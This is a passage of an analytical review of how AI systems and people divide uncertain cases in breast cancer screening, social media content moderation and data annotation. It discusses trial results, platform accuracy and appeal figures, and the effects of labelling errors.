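MASAI, a Swedish trial, provides the strongest evidence on detection because it randomly assigned women to screening with AI or standard screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), while radiologists did 44% less screen reading. Combining MASAI with two other prospective trials gave an increase of 13%, but the interval ranged from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. The proportion of women recalled for further tests changed little across the studies that reported it.

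In PRAIM, a prospective study, 119 German radiologists could use software that tagged examinations as normal and warned them if they were about to pass a highly suspicious one. In Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues prospectively studied 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI system cleared low-risk examinations by itself and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%.

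| | Germany, without AI | Germany, with AI | Spain, standard reading | Spain, AI triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 48 | 55 |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 14.9% | 17.9% | about 13% | about 13% |

The German figures are adjusted for differences between the two groups, so they differ from the raw counts given earlier. The Spanish predictive values can be calculated from the other two rows.

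Both programmes found more cancers, but neither total measures how accurately radiologists read the cases that AI did defer or would defer. In PRAIM, radiologists read everything, so the totals mix easy and hard examinations. In Spain, they read only the harder examinations, but with AI support. An improvement might come from that support, from having fewer normal examinations to read (which might also leave radiologists less tired), or from both.

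Every recall in the Spanish totals must have come from the examinations that radiologists read. If these were 36.4% of all examinations, radiologists recalled about 15% of the women in this group and falsely recalled about 13% of those in whom they found no cancer. The false recall rate was 4% when radiologists read everyone's mammograms in the standard way. As in the German control group, the rate was much higher in the group that radiologists read than in screening as a whole. AI support may have added some of those recalls, but the rate would still be more than 11% if all the false recalls from standard reading had fallen in this group.

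The Spanish radiologists found about 20 cancers per 1,000 examinations that they read, but this rate does not show how many they missed. Their sensitivity would be 91% if the queue contained 22 cancers per 1,000 examinations, but 74% if it contained 27. Only long follow-up of the women whom the radiologists cleared can establish the number missed, and it would have to keep those women separate from the ones whom the system cleared alone.

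PRAIM's data on alerts have the same gap on a smaller scale. When a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 examinations and accepted the alert on 1,077. The programme recalled 541 of those women and diagnosed cancer in 204. Some of the 204 might have been recalled anyway, because the other radiologist could have noticed the cancer. The published counts do not show how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer.

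*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, known as the GEMINI study, reports results from an additional human review of AI-flagged cases in live screening. The AI system flagged 1,345 cases, 12.4% of the total. The reviewers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The positive predictive value of these recalls was 20%, close to the 21.9% in the centre's routine screening.

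That similarity suggests that the reviewers set a sensible standard for recalls. They dismissed most warnings quickly, over half of them after looking at earlier mammograms. But a reviewer could reach a predictive value of 20% by recalling only the clearest cases and missing many others. The 11 diagnoses do not show how many cancers remained among the 1,290 women whom the reviewers cleared. The arbitration study in London suggests that some may have, since readers there dismissed correct warnings when earlier images were available.

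Eisemann and colleagues also used the PRAIM data to estimate the effect of full deferral for risk, in which the software would clear every examination it tagged as normal and radiologists would read the rest. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists had found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group, but had recalled 1,905 of the women. The estimate assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before. That assumption needs testing in a trial, because cancer would be more than twice as common in those examinations as in the usual queue.

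### AI as the reviewer of uncertain cases

People can also defer cases to an AI system. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* with four junior radiologists in Iran, who had two to five years of experience with mammograms. Each judged 300 cases, 60 of which showed cancer. The researchers counted answers of "incomplete" or "probably benign" as uncertain. In one arrangement, an AI system decided the uncertain cases, and the radiologists decided the others after seeing the AI output.

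This arrangement reached a sensitivity of 70.5% and a specificity of 91.1%. The paper calculates the gain over the unaided radiologists in two ways, which treat their uncertain answers differently. In the first, the radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 54.8% and a specificity of 83.6%, and both improvements were significant. In the second, they had 67.3% and 87.3%, and only the improvement in specificity was significant. The recall rate fell from 18.9% to 15.9%, and the share of recalls that were correct rose from 40% to 50%.

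Seeing the AI output explains some of this. In the second set of figures, it had already raised the radiologists' sensitivity to 70.5% before the AI decided any cases by itself. Letting the AI decide the cases the radiologists were uncertain about left sensitivity unchanged and raised specificity from 86.5% to 91.1%, so in these figures the benefit was that more healthy women were correctly cleared.

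The AI system was not better than the radiologists overall. Working alone, it found 80.6% of the cancers, but its specificity was only 75.4%. It seems to have helped because the radiologists passed it cases they judged poorly, much as the Dutch model passed radiologists the cases it classified poorly.

Four readers are too few to show that other junior radiologists would gain as much, and experienced ones might gain less. Individual readers were uncertain in anywhere from about 8% to 23% of their assessments. One in five cases showed cancer, far more than in screening. The researchers also left out cases that expert radiologists had originally classed as probably benign, which call for a follow-up examination. The test therefore lacked many of the cases that are ambiguous even to experts, and the AI system may have decided mainly cases that were hard only for beginners.

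## Content moderation: platform records and appeals

Social media platforms publish figures on millions of moderation decisions, but they learn about many of their mistakes only when somebody complains, and people complain about a small and unusual share of decisions. Platforms rarely recheck a hateful post that a moderator wrongly left up, whereas cancer screening programmes eventually learn about many of the cancers that radiologists missed.

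### How platforms route posts

In the simplest arrangement, a platform removes posts that a model rates as very likely to break a rule, leaves up those rated very unlikely to, and sends the rest to moderators. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, sets out the penalties behind this policy, which amounts to Chow's rule with unequal penalties. If the penalty is 5 for a missed violation, 10 for a wrongful removal and 1 for a review, the policy with the lowest expected penalty leaves up posts with less than a 20% chance of breaking a rule, removes those above 90% and sends the rest to review.

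Real moderation queues include some easy cases. In the European Union from January to June 2025, software made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of unpaid content, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Moderators handled user reports and posts that software had selected for their severity, speed of spread and likelihood of breaking a rule. A viral threat may therefore go to a person even if the model classifies it with high confidence. The easy cases should make the selection effect smaller than under deferral based only on model confidence.

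Facebook relies on people much more to enforce some rules than others. Bullying, hateful conduct, and violence and incitement together accounted for an eighth of its removals, but half of those that software did not make alone. Under these rules, the same words or footage can be a violation in one post and harmless in another. A slur may be an insult from a stranger but friendly between members of the group it targets. Sarcastic praise for an attack looks like real praise. Footage of a bombing may be news on one account and propaganda on another, and a nickname that means nothing to most readers may be a threat in one town.

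The training data for such posts contains both answers for nearly the same text, so a well-calibrated model gives them a probability in the middle. The information that would settle the question is often outside the post, in the conversation around it or in local events. A moderator who can see that context has an advantage over the model, like the doctor who can order further tests. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit, reports that content on which moderators disagree is also harder for models, so moderators and models share at least some of the difficulty.

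### Contested posts that never reach the queue

Some models score contested posts outside the middle band. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from news sites and compared its scores with the share of human raters who had called each comment toxic. The model's confidence was almost unrelated to how evenly the raters had split (correlation −0.04). When it gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. One sarcastic comment about the victims of a shooting received 96% from the model, although only 30% of raters had called it toxic. With the thresholds in the example above, the platform would remove that comment without review.

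Yadav's partial remedy was to ask the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and measure its uncertainty across the answers. This measure ranked a comment from the most disputed quarter above another comment 75% of the time, compared with 46% for the model's plain confidence and 50% for guessing. The improvement was much smaller on a subset of 435 comments (61% against 56%), and specialised moderation models did better without this measure. Plain confidence better predicted which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes. A platform therefore has to decide whether it should show moderators the most disputed posts or the most serious errors, because a single confidence score may not identify both.

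The sample had a higher share of disputed comments than ordinary traffic, so these figures do not show how many such comments would escape human review on a real platform. If many did, moderators' accuracy on the queue would look better than their accuracy on contested posts.

### A simulated moderator who is always right

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) is an early formal treatment of moderation with limited review capacity. The researchers trained and tested models on about 200,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, then tried them on a million comments from news sites to imitate deployment on unfamiliar material. The simulated moderator could review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

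Their measure of how well the model chooses comments for review is review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments on which the model would have been wrong. It determines the accuracy of the whole system, which they call oracle-model collaborative accuracy:

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

They preferred a second version based on the area under the curve, because plain accuracy is a poor measure when only about 2.5% of comments are toxic, as in the news-site collection.

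Platforms commonly send moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan and colleagues found that sending the most uncertain comments instead improved the combined results of models and moderators for every type of model they tested, and raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The efficiency gain disappeared when moderators could review a large share of comments. The models wrongly flagged comments more often than they missed violations, so a long list of high-scoring comments included many of their errors.

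The word "oracle" in the name of the measure refers to an assumption that the moderator labels every comment correctly. Without it, the formula needs one more term:

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × (review efficiency − moderators' error rate on the queue)

Human review improves accuracy only if moderators make fewer errors than the model would on the same comments. Suppose moderators review 10% of comments, and the model would have been wrong on 40% of these. Moderators who make no errors would raise the system's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Moderators who are wrong on 30% of these comments would raise it by 1 point, and those who are wrong on 40% would not raise it at all.

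The assumption also favours sending moderators uncertain comments if people find those harder to judge than high-scoring ones. But where the difference in review efficiency is 30 points, moderators' error rate would have to be 30 points higher on the uncertain comments to cancel that advantage. The case for sending uncertain comments is therefore fairly robust to moderators' errors, but the predicted size of the benefit is not. Kivlichan and colleagues left tests with real moderators to future work and noted that the difficulty of rating a comment can depend on its text in unexpected ways.

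*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) also leaves that step to future work. Its method has several AI agents judge a post and routes it according to whether they disagree about the verdict, the reasons or both. This was better than simpler measures at finding posts on which human annotators disagreed. The study it proposes would compare the method with confidence-based routing on the quality, consistency and speed of reviewers' decisions. Such a study also needs realistic assumptions about reviewer capacity, since a simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that moderation with the staff numbers platforms report would prevent only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate.

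Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test on celebrity impersonations in which new language models outperformed the company's existing automation and human review. Meta gave no accuracy figures and did not single out the cases where a model was uncertain.

### Published accuracy and appeal figures

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their moderation, including, according to the European Commission, the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. Meta also publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025 it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This measure is a positive predictive value that combines removals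 by software and by people, and it leaves out violations that stayed up.

TikTok's figures mainly cover automation. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that TikTok described 97.6% of automated decisions as confirmed correct. TikTok (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of that year, but that figure covered its "moderation systems" as a whole, so accuracy did not necessarily fall. These accuracy figures could come from a random audit or from the share of removals that nobody successfully appealed, which would be a much easier test. TikTok's EU moderation staff fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Drecksler (2026).

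Appeals produce much lower figures. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Act began to apply, and that the platforms have reversed 30% of them. The next table gives rates for Facebook, calculated from Meta's counts for the first half of 2025. The rates are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals.

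| Reason for removal | Removed by software | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55% |
| Restricted goods and services | 71% | 13 | 39% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16% |
| All removals | 81% | 9 | 35% |

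Facebook reversed a smaller share of contested removals under the three rules that depend most on human moderators. Moderators may be more accurate than software under those rules. But the person reviewing an appeal applies the same rule with similar training, and may repeat the first moderator's reading of it. Meta's counts of restored posts do not separate removals by people from removals by software, so they cannot show the reversal rate for human decisions.

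Meta does publish an overturn rate for automated actions, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For posts on Facebook alone, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined rate is lower than the rate for any of the languages, probably because it also covers actions such as closing fake accounts, which Meta does in very large numbers. It is therefore a poor guide to how often software misjudges posts in a particular language, such as Italian, for which the rate was 23.1%.

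Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. The largest set of results here is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers six platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's staff judge whether a decision followed the platform's own policies. They disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 disputes in which they could review the content. The rate was 52% for removed content, 63% for content left up and 35% for suspended accounts. In another 7,378 disputes, the platform did not supply the content and the centre found for the user by default. Counting those as disagreements would raise the rate to 88%, although the centre had not seen the content.

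The centre ruled against platforms much more often than Facebook reversed its own decisions. When users contested removals for hateful conduct, Facebook restored 12% of the posts. The centre overturned 45% of the hate speech removals it reviewed, though it reviewed only 77. When people complained that Facebook had wrongly left up a post they had reported, Facebook removed it in about 10% of cases, while the centre found against the platforms in 63% of such disputes. The two bodies receive different cases and may also interpret the rules differently, but readers can't tell from the published rates how much each factor contributes.

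### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Appeal figures include only decisions that someone contested, so the share of complaints that are justified can change even when the platform's accuracy does not. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 30% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed complain. If 7% of the users who did break a rule also complain, 32% of all complaints will be justified. If only 3% of them complain, 53% will be justified.

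Many errors also go uncontested. If 90% of Facebook's removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 were correct, about 2.4 million were wrong. Facebook restored 786,000 posts after complaints, about a third of that number, and some of those restorations may not have corrected an error.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company restores content that it removed incorrectly "or when circumstances change". In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech, so a moderator might have restored a post that a colleague had correctly removed under the old rules a few weeks earlier. A user may also explain a joke, or supply the rest of a conversation, that the first moderator never saw. Other restorations follow technical errors, such as a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity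 Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

A dispute may not have a yes-or-no answer. One photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with blurred nipples. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the picture but showing it only to adults. By that standard, the moderator was wrong to remove it but would also have been wrong to leave it up for everyone.

These figures do not separate deferred posts from the rest, which is the main problem with using them to measure the selection effect. A high reversal rate for hate speech could come from the software's confident mistakes, moderators' errors on deferred posts, or both.

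### An audit of the queue

To measure queue accuracy, a platform could draw random samples from the posts that software left up, those it removed and those it deferred. It would mix posts from the first two groups, unmarked, into moderators' normal work. At least two experts should then independently judge each sampled post without knowing the model's score, what the software did with the post or what the moderator decided. The experts would need the rule that applied when the moderator decided and the same context the moderator had, because otherwise the audit would count rule changes or new information as a moderator's mistake.

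The results need weighting, because the three groups differ enormously in size. Here is an invented example.

| | Share of all posts | Moderators right |
|---|---|---|
| Left up by software | 95% | 99% |
| Removed by software | 3% | 92% |
| Deferred | 2% | 75% |

Weighted by the size of each group, moderators' accuracy is 98.3%, about 23 points higher than their 75% accuracy on deferred posts. A simple average of the three rows would be 88.7%, which would make the gap look like 14 points. With 1,000 deferred posts in the sample, the 75% figure would have a margin of error of just under 3 points. The experts' answers would also show how often the model would have been right on the deferred posts, and the gain from review is the difference between that rate and the moderators' 75%.

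Most of the 98.3% comes from harmless posts that nobody would mistake for violations, so the audit should report violations and harmless posts separately. Violations are scarce outside the queue. Meta puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at about 0.2%, and at that rate a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about two examples. To find enough violations, the platform would have to sample far more of the posts that software left up, or oversample those with higher scores and weight the results to correct for it. It should add the extra posts to moderators' work gradually, since a sudden change in the mix could alter how they judge.

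Such an audit would resemble what platforms already do. Meta says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and its reviewers. Reporting the results for deferred posts separately would show how accurate decisions in the queue are, and only the hidden posts would require new work from moderators.

### Reviewer error or an ambiguous rule

No test can settle whether a joke breaks a rule against hateful conduct the way a biopsy can usually settle whether a radiologist was right, so "correct" has to mean something like "what the people responsible for the rule would decide after careful thought". Yadav similarly argues that an even split among raters reflects a conflict of values rather than a 50% chance that removal is objectively wrong, and that passing the post to a person gives that person the authority to decide but does not necessarily uncover a truth.

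Measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of standard. Suppose 70% of trained moderators would remove a type of post and 30% would leave it up. If the majority's decision counts as correct, the average moderator is right 70% of the time. If the platform instead checks each decision against that of one randomly chosen colleague, the two agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

One explanation for disagreement among moderators is reviewer error. Moderators work fast, may not know the local language well and sometimes overlook an exception in a long policy. If this explanation is right, the rule has an answer that experts with more time would find, and training should make moderators agree more often. Meta's measurements offer some support. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes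 to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. The better-trained reviewers may have been recognising violations that they used to miss.

The same figures fit the other reading, that the rule had not settled how to treat certain borderline pictures and the training did. A rule against praising violence, for instance, may not say whether "he had it coming" counts when the dead man was a dictator. Two careful moderators can disagree without either being mistaken, and studying the text further won't help them. Yadav cites research showing that raters' identities and beliefs shape what they judge to be toxic. Kivlichan and colleagues treat raters' different understandings of the guidelines as uncertainty in the data, which a model cannot reduce by training on more examples. The platform could reduce it by writing a clearer rule.

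A platform could find out which explanation applies to which posts. If the same moderator gives different answers to the same post a month apart, carelessness or haste is a likely cause. If each moderator is consistent but they disagree with one another, and the disputed posts cluster around one clause, the clause probably needs rewriting. Consistency alone does not prove that the rule is ambiguous, because a moderator can misread a clear rule the same way every time. Having the moderators discuss the post would help to distinguish a misreading from an ambiguous rule, since a person who has overlooked an exception will usually concede when a colleague points it out.

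A platform should not count every disagreement as an error until it has decided what its rule means for the posts that divide experts. Suppose the experts in an audit agree with one another on 80% of deferred posts, and moderators match them on 85% of those. Moderators' accuracy across the queue is then 68% if all their decisions on the remaining posts count as wrong, and 88% if all count as right. More training for moderators could improve the 85%, but it would not narrow the 20-point range, which comes from the posts that divided the experts.

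## Data annotation: labelling studies

Annotation projects often have several people label the same item, so researchers can see which items the labellers disagree on. Researchers use the labels to train or test models, or to measure things such as the share of speeches that mention taxes.

Active learning is a way of choosing which items people label. Researchers train a model on a few labelled examples and use it to score a large unlabelled pool. People label the examples the model is least certain about, the researchers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels than random selection would need. The selection works like confidence-based deferral, except that the person's answer becomes training data instead of deciding a case. Researchers have been giving people these uncertain examples since at least 1992, which makes annotation the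 oldest test of the selection effect.

### Early experiments

*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes the first attempt to have people label an algorithm's hard cases, made by Lang and Baum in 1992. They were trying to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and their algorithm generated examples near the boundary between two digits for people to label. A typical example was a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the project failed.

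The blur is a more extreme case than real examples from a pool, because nobody had written it and it had no right answer. Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005), in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, measured how hard people find the real examples that active learning selects. Two doctoral students in astrophysics each marked four kinds of phrase, such as the names of telescopes and of celestial objects, in 1,000 randomly chosen sentences from astronomy abstracts. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them. The students worked without the ranking, so any difference in how much they agreed with each other must come from the sentences.

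Over all 1,000 sentences, the students' agreement was 85.5%. This is an F-score, which treats one student's phrases as the answers and scores the other's against them. The paper's breakdown of their disagreements implies that agreement was about 2.5 points lower on the 100 sentences where the models disagreed most on average. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the students' agreement was weak, from −0.09 to −0.145 depending on the measure. More than 95% of the students' disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended, so the task left little room for larger mistakes.

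With active learning, the model still needed only about 24,000 words of selected text to reach the accuracy it reached with 39,000 words of random text, a reduction of 38.5%. But the selected sentences tended to take slightly longer to label per word, so working time probably fell by less. *dopanim* (2024), a study of photographs of easily confused animals, also found that people took almost a second longer to label images chosen for the model's uncertainty than random ones. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024), people's confidence in their labels kept falling over successive rounds, possibly because the system gave increasing weight to the model's uncertainty when it chose emails.

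### Selected examples that models cannot learn

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning methods on questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. This was because the models never learned to answer 25–30% of the questions and stayed uncertain about them, so active learning kept selecting them. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly questions of this kind, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection.

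The researchers inspected a random sample of the unlearnable questions and found that all fell into recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?") or using outside knowledge. Others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

The study took its answers from existing datasets, so it measures what models could learn, not how well people answer. But the groups of questions would pose very different problems for a reviewer. Almost anyone can read a word on a car, while two people asked about a crowded shelf may name different objects and both be right.

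Later results also vary with the pool. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) simulated active learning with perfect labels and found that it beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 points on three small datasets. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable advantage for any of four selection methods when classifying German TikTok comments by whether they expressed hostility towards immigrants. A language model had already removed comments on other subjects, which may have reduced the benefit of active learning.

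### Language models that label most items

Hakimi and colleagues also found that human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 for $28. Classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels. At such prices, many projects have a language model label everything and ask people only about items it seems unsure about. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of combining human and model labelling.

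*CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. The researchers asked ChatGPT each question in seven wordings and took varied answers as a sign of uncertainty. They kept ChatGPT's labels for the items it answered most consistently, used human labels for the rest, and trained a classifier on the mixture. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores (out of 100) for sorting news stories by topic.

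| Share labelled by ChatGPT | 0% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items divided at random | 88.2 | 85.8 | 79.8 | 82.6 |
| Items divided by consistency | 88.2 | 88.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 |

ChatGPT could label 40% of the news stories without lowering the score. For tweets about abortion, which the classifier sorted by the writer's stance, having ChatGPT label even 20% lowered the score from 60.2 to 58.2. Asking ChatGPT to state its confidence was less useful. It gave 94% of the news stories a confidence of at least 0.8, and on pairs of sentences that might be paraphrases, its more confident answers matched the human labels less often.

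Li and colleagues treated the existing human labels as correct, so their simulated annotators never made a mistake on the deferred items, like the perfect moderator in Kivlichan and colleagues' simulation. One item that was hard for ChatGPT was a story about a phone company launching a handset that streams video. The dataset's label was "Sci/Tech" and ChatGPT's was "Business", but a human annotator could easily have chosen either.

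Some hard items never reach a person because the model is confident in its wrong answers. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a cheap model called Jev on 18 tasks. On a task about empathy, Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items but labelled only 38.3% of those correctly, barely above the task's base rate of 37.1%.

### How people do on the uncertain items

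The best evidence on people's answers comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns fiscal policy, and wrote a codebook (a set of labelling rules) for each. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, independently labelled 100 texts per study. Then 165 people recruited online each labelled 20 texts from one study: the ten the models had agreed on most and the ten they had agreed on least.

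The researchers measured disagreement as the chance that two randomly drawn answers to the same text differ. Among the online workers, this chance was 14 points higher on the texts that divided the models. If every text has a right answer and people err independently, two people who are each right 90% of the time disagree on 18% of texts, and two who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32%. A rise of 14 points could therefore reflect a drop of about ten points in accuracy. The gap between a real queue and the average text would be smaller, because the experiment compared the two extremes.

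Models also disagreed more often on texts that divided the three students. In the seven studies on which the students agreed most, the chance that two models differed was 7.5% when the students were unanimous and 25% when they were split. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person label a text differently, the difference should not automatically count as the model's mistake, because such texts often divide people too.

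That conclusion may partly reflect the codebooks, which the researchers drew up from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5. The students also had no training or practice round. Annotators with better instructions might have found fewer texts ambiguous. However, the main findings held when the researchers repeated the exercise with the original, more detailed codebooks of three studies.

Two other studies compare people with a model at different levels of confidence, but neither measures people's accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and a language model judged which of two stories was more like a third. They agreed 92.8% of the time when the model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, but no more often than chance when it rated it 2 or 3. Agreement falls to chance if either the people or the model are guessing, so the drop could come from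 the model's guessing alone.

For *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked details that a language model had extracted from clinical trial plans. They confirmed 35 of the 40 answers in which the model was least confident and all 24 in a random sample, so review would have changed few answers in either group. But the experts may have accepted some answers too readily if they could see the model's answers while checking. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites research from 2025 in which annotators who saw a model's label tended to defer to it.

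### How wrong labels affect later results

If people mislabel hard items more often, their errors will be concentrated near the boundary between classes. How much these errors matter depends on how the labels are used.

Uy used a simulation to separate two possible harms from wrong labels when a classifier is trained with active learning. Active learning may collect more wrong labels because it selects hard examples, and each wrong label near the classifier's decision boundary may do more harm than one elsewhere. Uy added errors at the same average rate in two ways, making them either equally likely on every example or more likely on examples that were hard for a separate model to classify. On breast tumour data, concentrating the errors on hard examples reduced active learning's advantage by a further 0.8 to 1.3 points at six of eight error rates. On banknote and telescope-signal data, it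 made no reliable difference.

Uy then compared the two kinds of error, matching the share of wrong labels that active learning collected, and found no reliable sign that errors near the boundary did more harm. On the telescope data they did less harm at two error rates, by 1.4 and 1.9 points. Uy does not explain this result, but one possibility is that an error far from the boundary contradicts many similar examples, while errors on both sides of the boundary partly cancel out. A classifier can therefore tolerate many boundary errors, at least if they are not all in the same direction. Even when an average of 30% of labels were wrong, active learning did no worse than random selection, averaged over the whole run.

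Boundary errors are more harmful when the labels are used to compare two good models, because such models differ mainly on hard items. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and both models are right on the 900 easy ones. On the 100 hard ones, one model is right on 70 and the other on 50, so the true difference over the whole test is 2 points. Thirty wrong labels spread at random would shrink the measured difference to about 1.9 points, if they were independent of the models' errors. If all thirty fell on hard items, it would shrink to 0.8 points. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person rechecked disputed items in benchmarks for models that judge other models' answers. The corrections shifted the measured difference between Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 by 1.7 points in one comparison and 3.3 in another, both times in GPT-6's favour.

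The direction of the errors matters most when estimating a proportion. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 comments is hostile. A model correctly labels 9,000 clear comments, 900 of them hostile, and defers the other 1,000, of which 500 are hostile. The true share is 14%. The table shows how 200 wrong labels would affect the estimate.

| Where the 200 errors fall | Comments labelled hostile | Estimated share |
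|---|---|---|
| Deferred comments, 100 missed and 100 wrongly flagged | 1,400 | 14.0% |
| Deferred comments, 150 missed and 50 wrongly flagged | 1,300 | 13.0% |
| All comments, at random | 1,544 | 15.4% |

People mislabelled a fifth of the deferred comments, but these errors don't affect the estimate of how many comments are hostile if equal numbers go in each direction. Random errors distort the estimate more, because most comments are harmless and so most of the errors label a harmless comment as hostile. Annotators who are unsure may also all lean the same way, for instance by calling a comment harmless unless the hostility is plain. Their errors then add up, and collecting more comments does not remove the bias.

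Some deferred comments may have no settled answer, in which case the share of hostile comments has no single true value. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range that counts every ambiguous text first as negative and then as positive. If all 1,000 deferred comments were ambiguous, the range would run from 9% to 19%. If clearer rules settled 600 of them, and half of those were labelled hostile, it would narrow to between 12% and 16%. Instead of having people examine every text for ambiguity, the researchers use disagreement among several models as a first estimate, have people check a random sample, and correct the estimate by the average difference between the two.

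### Remedies for hard items

The largest measured improvement came from rewriting the rules. Nakamura and colleagues gave one task clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three students, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, but two of the weaker language models did worse with the longer instructions. Hakimi and colleagues also saw higher agreement after they replaced one overall question with two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement was 0.175 in an early pilot with the single question and 0.49 in a later pilot with both, on slightly different measures. Experts have to spend time improving the rules only once, however many items are then labelled.

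Hakimi and colleagues' spending works out at about 5 cents per judgement. The table shows how often a majority vote of several annotators is right if they err independently, and what their labels for 1,000 hard items would cost at that price.

| | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people would be right | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% of people would be right | 70% | 78% | 84% |
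| 40% of people would be right | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Cost of 1,000 items | $51 | $153 | $255 |

Majority voting lowers accuracy on items that most people get wrong. For example, if everyone labels half the items in a queue correctly, and only 40% of people are right on each of the other items, average accuracy is 70%. Taking the majority of three labels per item would lower it to about 68%. Average accuracy on a queue is therefore not enough to tell whether extra labels will help.

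*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that combining several people's labels generally worked better than looking for the one best annotator for each item. But in every dataset, some items received only wrong labels. For one world news story, nine annotators chose business and the tenth chose sports. Angluin and colleagues make the same point in theory, that repeating a question corrects random slips but not errors that recur every time. Where repetition does help, Goh and Mueller's method in *ActiveLab* (2023) can reduce the number of labels needed. It estimates whether relabelling an old item or labelling a new one would be more informative, and it produced more accurate classifiers with far fewer labels than a wide range of other methods.

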